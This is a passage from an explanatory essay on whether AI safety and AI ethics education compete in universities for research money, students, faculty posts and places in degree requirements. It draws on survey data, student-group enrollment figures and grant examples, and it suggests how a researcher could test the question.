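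The survey provides a better test of competition for money. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had kept them from doing research with human participants, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Lack of funding averaged 2.1 among technical researchers, 2.2 among those who study AI's social side, 2.3 among the philosophically minded and 2.6 among governance researchers. These differences were not statistically significant. The technical researchers' ratings don't suggest that they had plenty of money for this work. But the question covered only studies with human participants, so the answers don't show who has more money overall.

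Some kinds of research also cost more than others. One interviewee lost a grant and had to drop a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000, which presumably leaves out salaries. Two researchers with equal grants may therefore produce very different numbers of papers, and a hiring committee that counts papers would favor the one doing computational work.

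The Toronto team adds that funders can discourage people from applying. A call for proposals on "alignment", such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, signals that the funder wants technical work. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had noticed safety funders becoming more open to social research.

The sample limits these findings. The team recruited mainly from the same conference and its own contacts, and about 91 percent of respondents were in North America or Europe. Interviewees volunteered, so they were probably already friendly to research with people. Nearly 71 percent of survey respondents worked at universities, but the questions were about research, not about who gets a lectureship or a slot in the curriculum. The remark about "money and presence" is one person's impression of one event, so it is weak evidence about teaching.

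### Too many students and too few teachers

Harvard can't meet the demand for its ethics modules or for Barak's safety course, and student groups have the same problem. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received 244 applications for its introductory programs in fall 2025 and accepted about 80. Its organizers think they lost several very good people because they didn't have room. In spring it accepted 89 of 115 applicants. But by the end, the technical discussion groups had shrunk to about half their starting size.

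The Georgia Tech organizers write that there is "a lot of competition" for students' attention. They mean prestigious careers and other clubs with better posters, and they don't mention ethics courses.

When both sides turn students away, the shortage for now is of teachers, and competition for them is more plausible. The Georgia Tech group says its graduates get stuck because few professors work on safety. More than six professors have verbally agreed to contribute to a research center, and the computing dean has approved it. If the center eventually needs new faculty, someone will have to decide which posts to give up. Northeastern avoided part of the problem by having two departments jointly fund its ethics teachers.

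Degrees also have limited room for courses. Basl and colleagues argue for modules partly because some computing degrees are too full for another required course. But a safety elective usually competes with other electives, such as computer vision, rather than with a compulsory ethics course that accreditors expect.

That changes if a department lets the safety course satisfy the ethics requirement. In a department with 200 graduates a year, a safety course with 65 places could draw about a third of them away from the ethics course, and those students might graduate without studying privacy law or whistleblowing. The argument over the word "responsible" matters most here. One teacher in Mozilla's network calls responsible computing "an invitation to engage with deep questions about power", while an engineering course may treat it as four properties to build into a product. A catalog could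 use either definition, but the choice would affect which courses meet the requirement.

There is also evidence that both sides are growing and sometimes cooperate. MIT's program on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing funded eight more research projects in August 2026, on subjects from equity in music to AI governance (Diehl (2026), in *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers*). In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $140,000 for a three-day conference that Harvard's student safety group would run with the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society (Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*). Growth doesn't rule out rivalry, since one side could be growing more slowly than it would have alone.

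A researcher could check this fairly easily. The team that counted AI majors in 2026 already has a large collection of program pages, and web archives hold older versions of many of them. These pages could show whether departments that added a safety course after 2022 were more likely than similar departments to drop an ethics requirement or let the new course satisfy it. The comparison would have to match departments by size and wealth, because a rich department can afford to add both. Job advertisements from the same departments would help to show whether ethics posts had become safety posts or whether, as with Conitzer, the same person could have applied for either.
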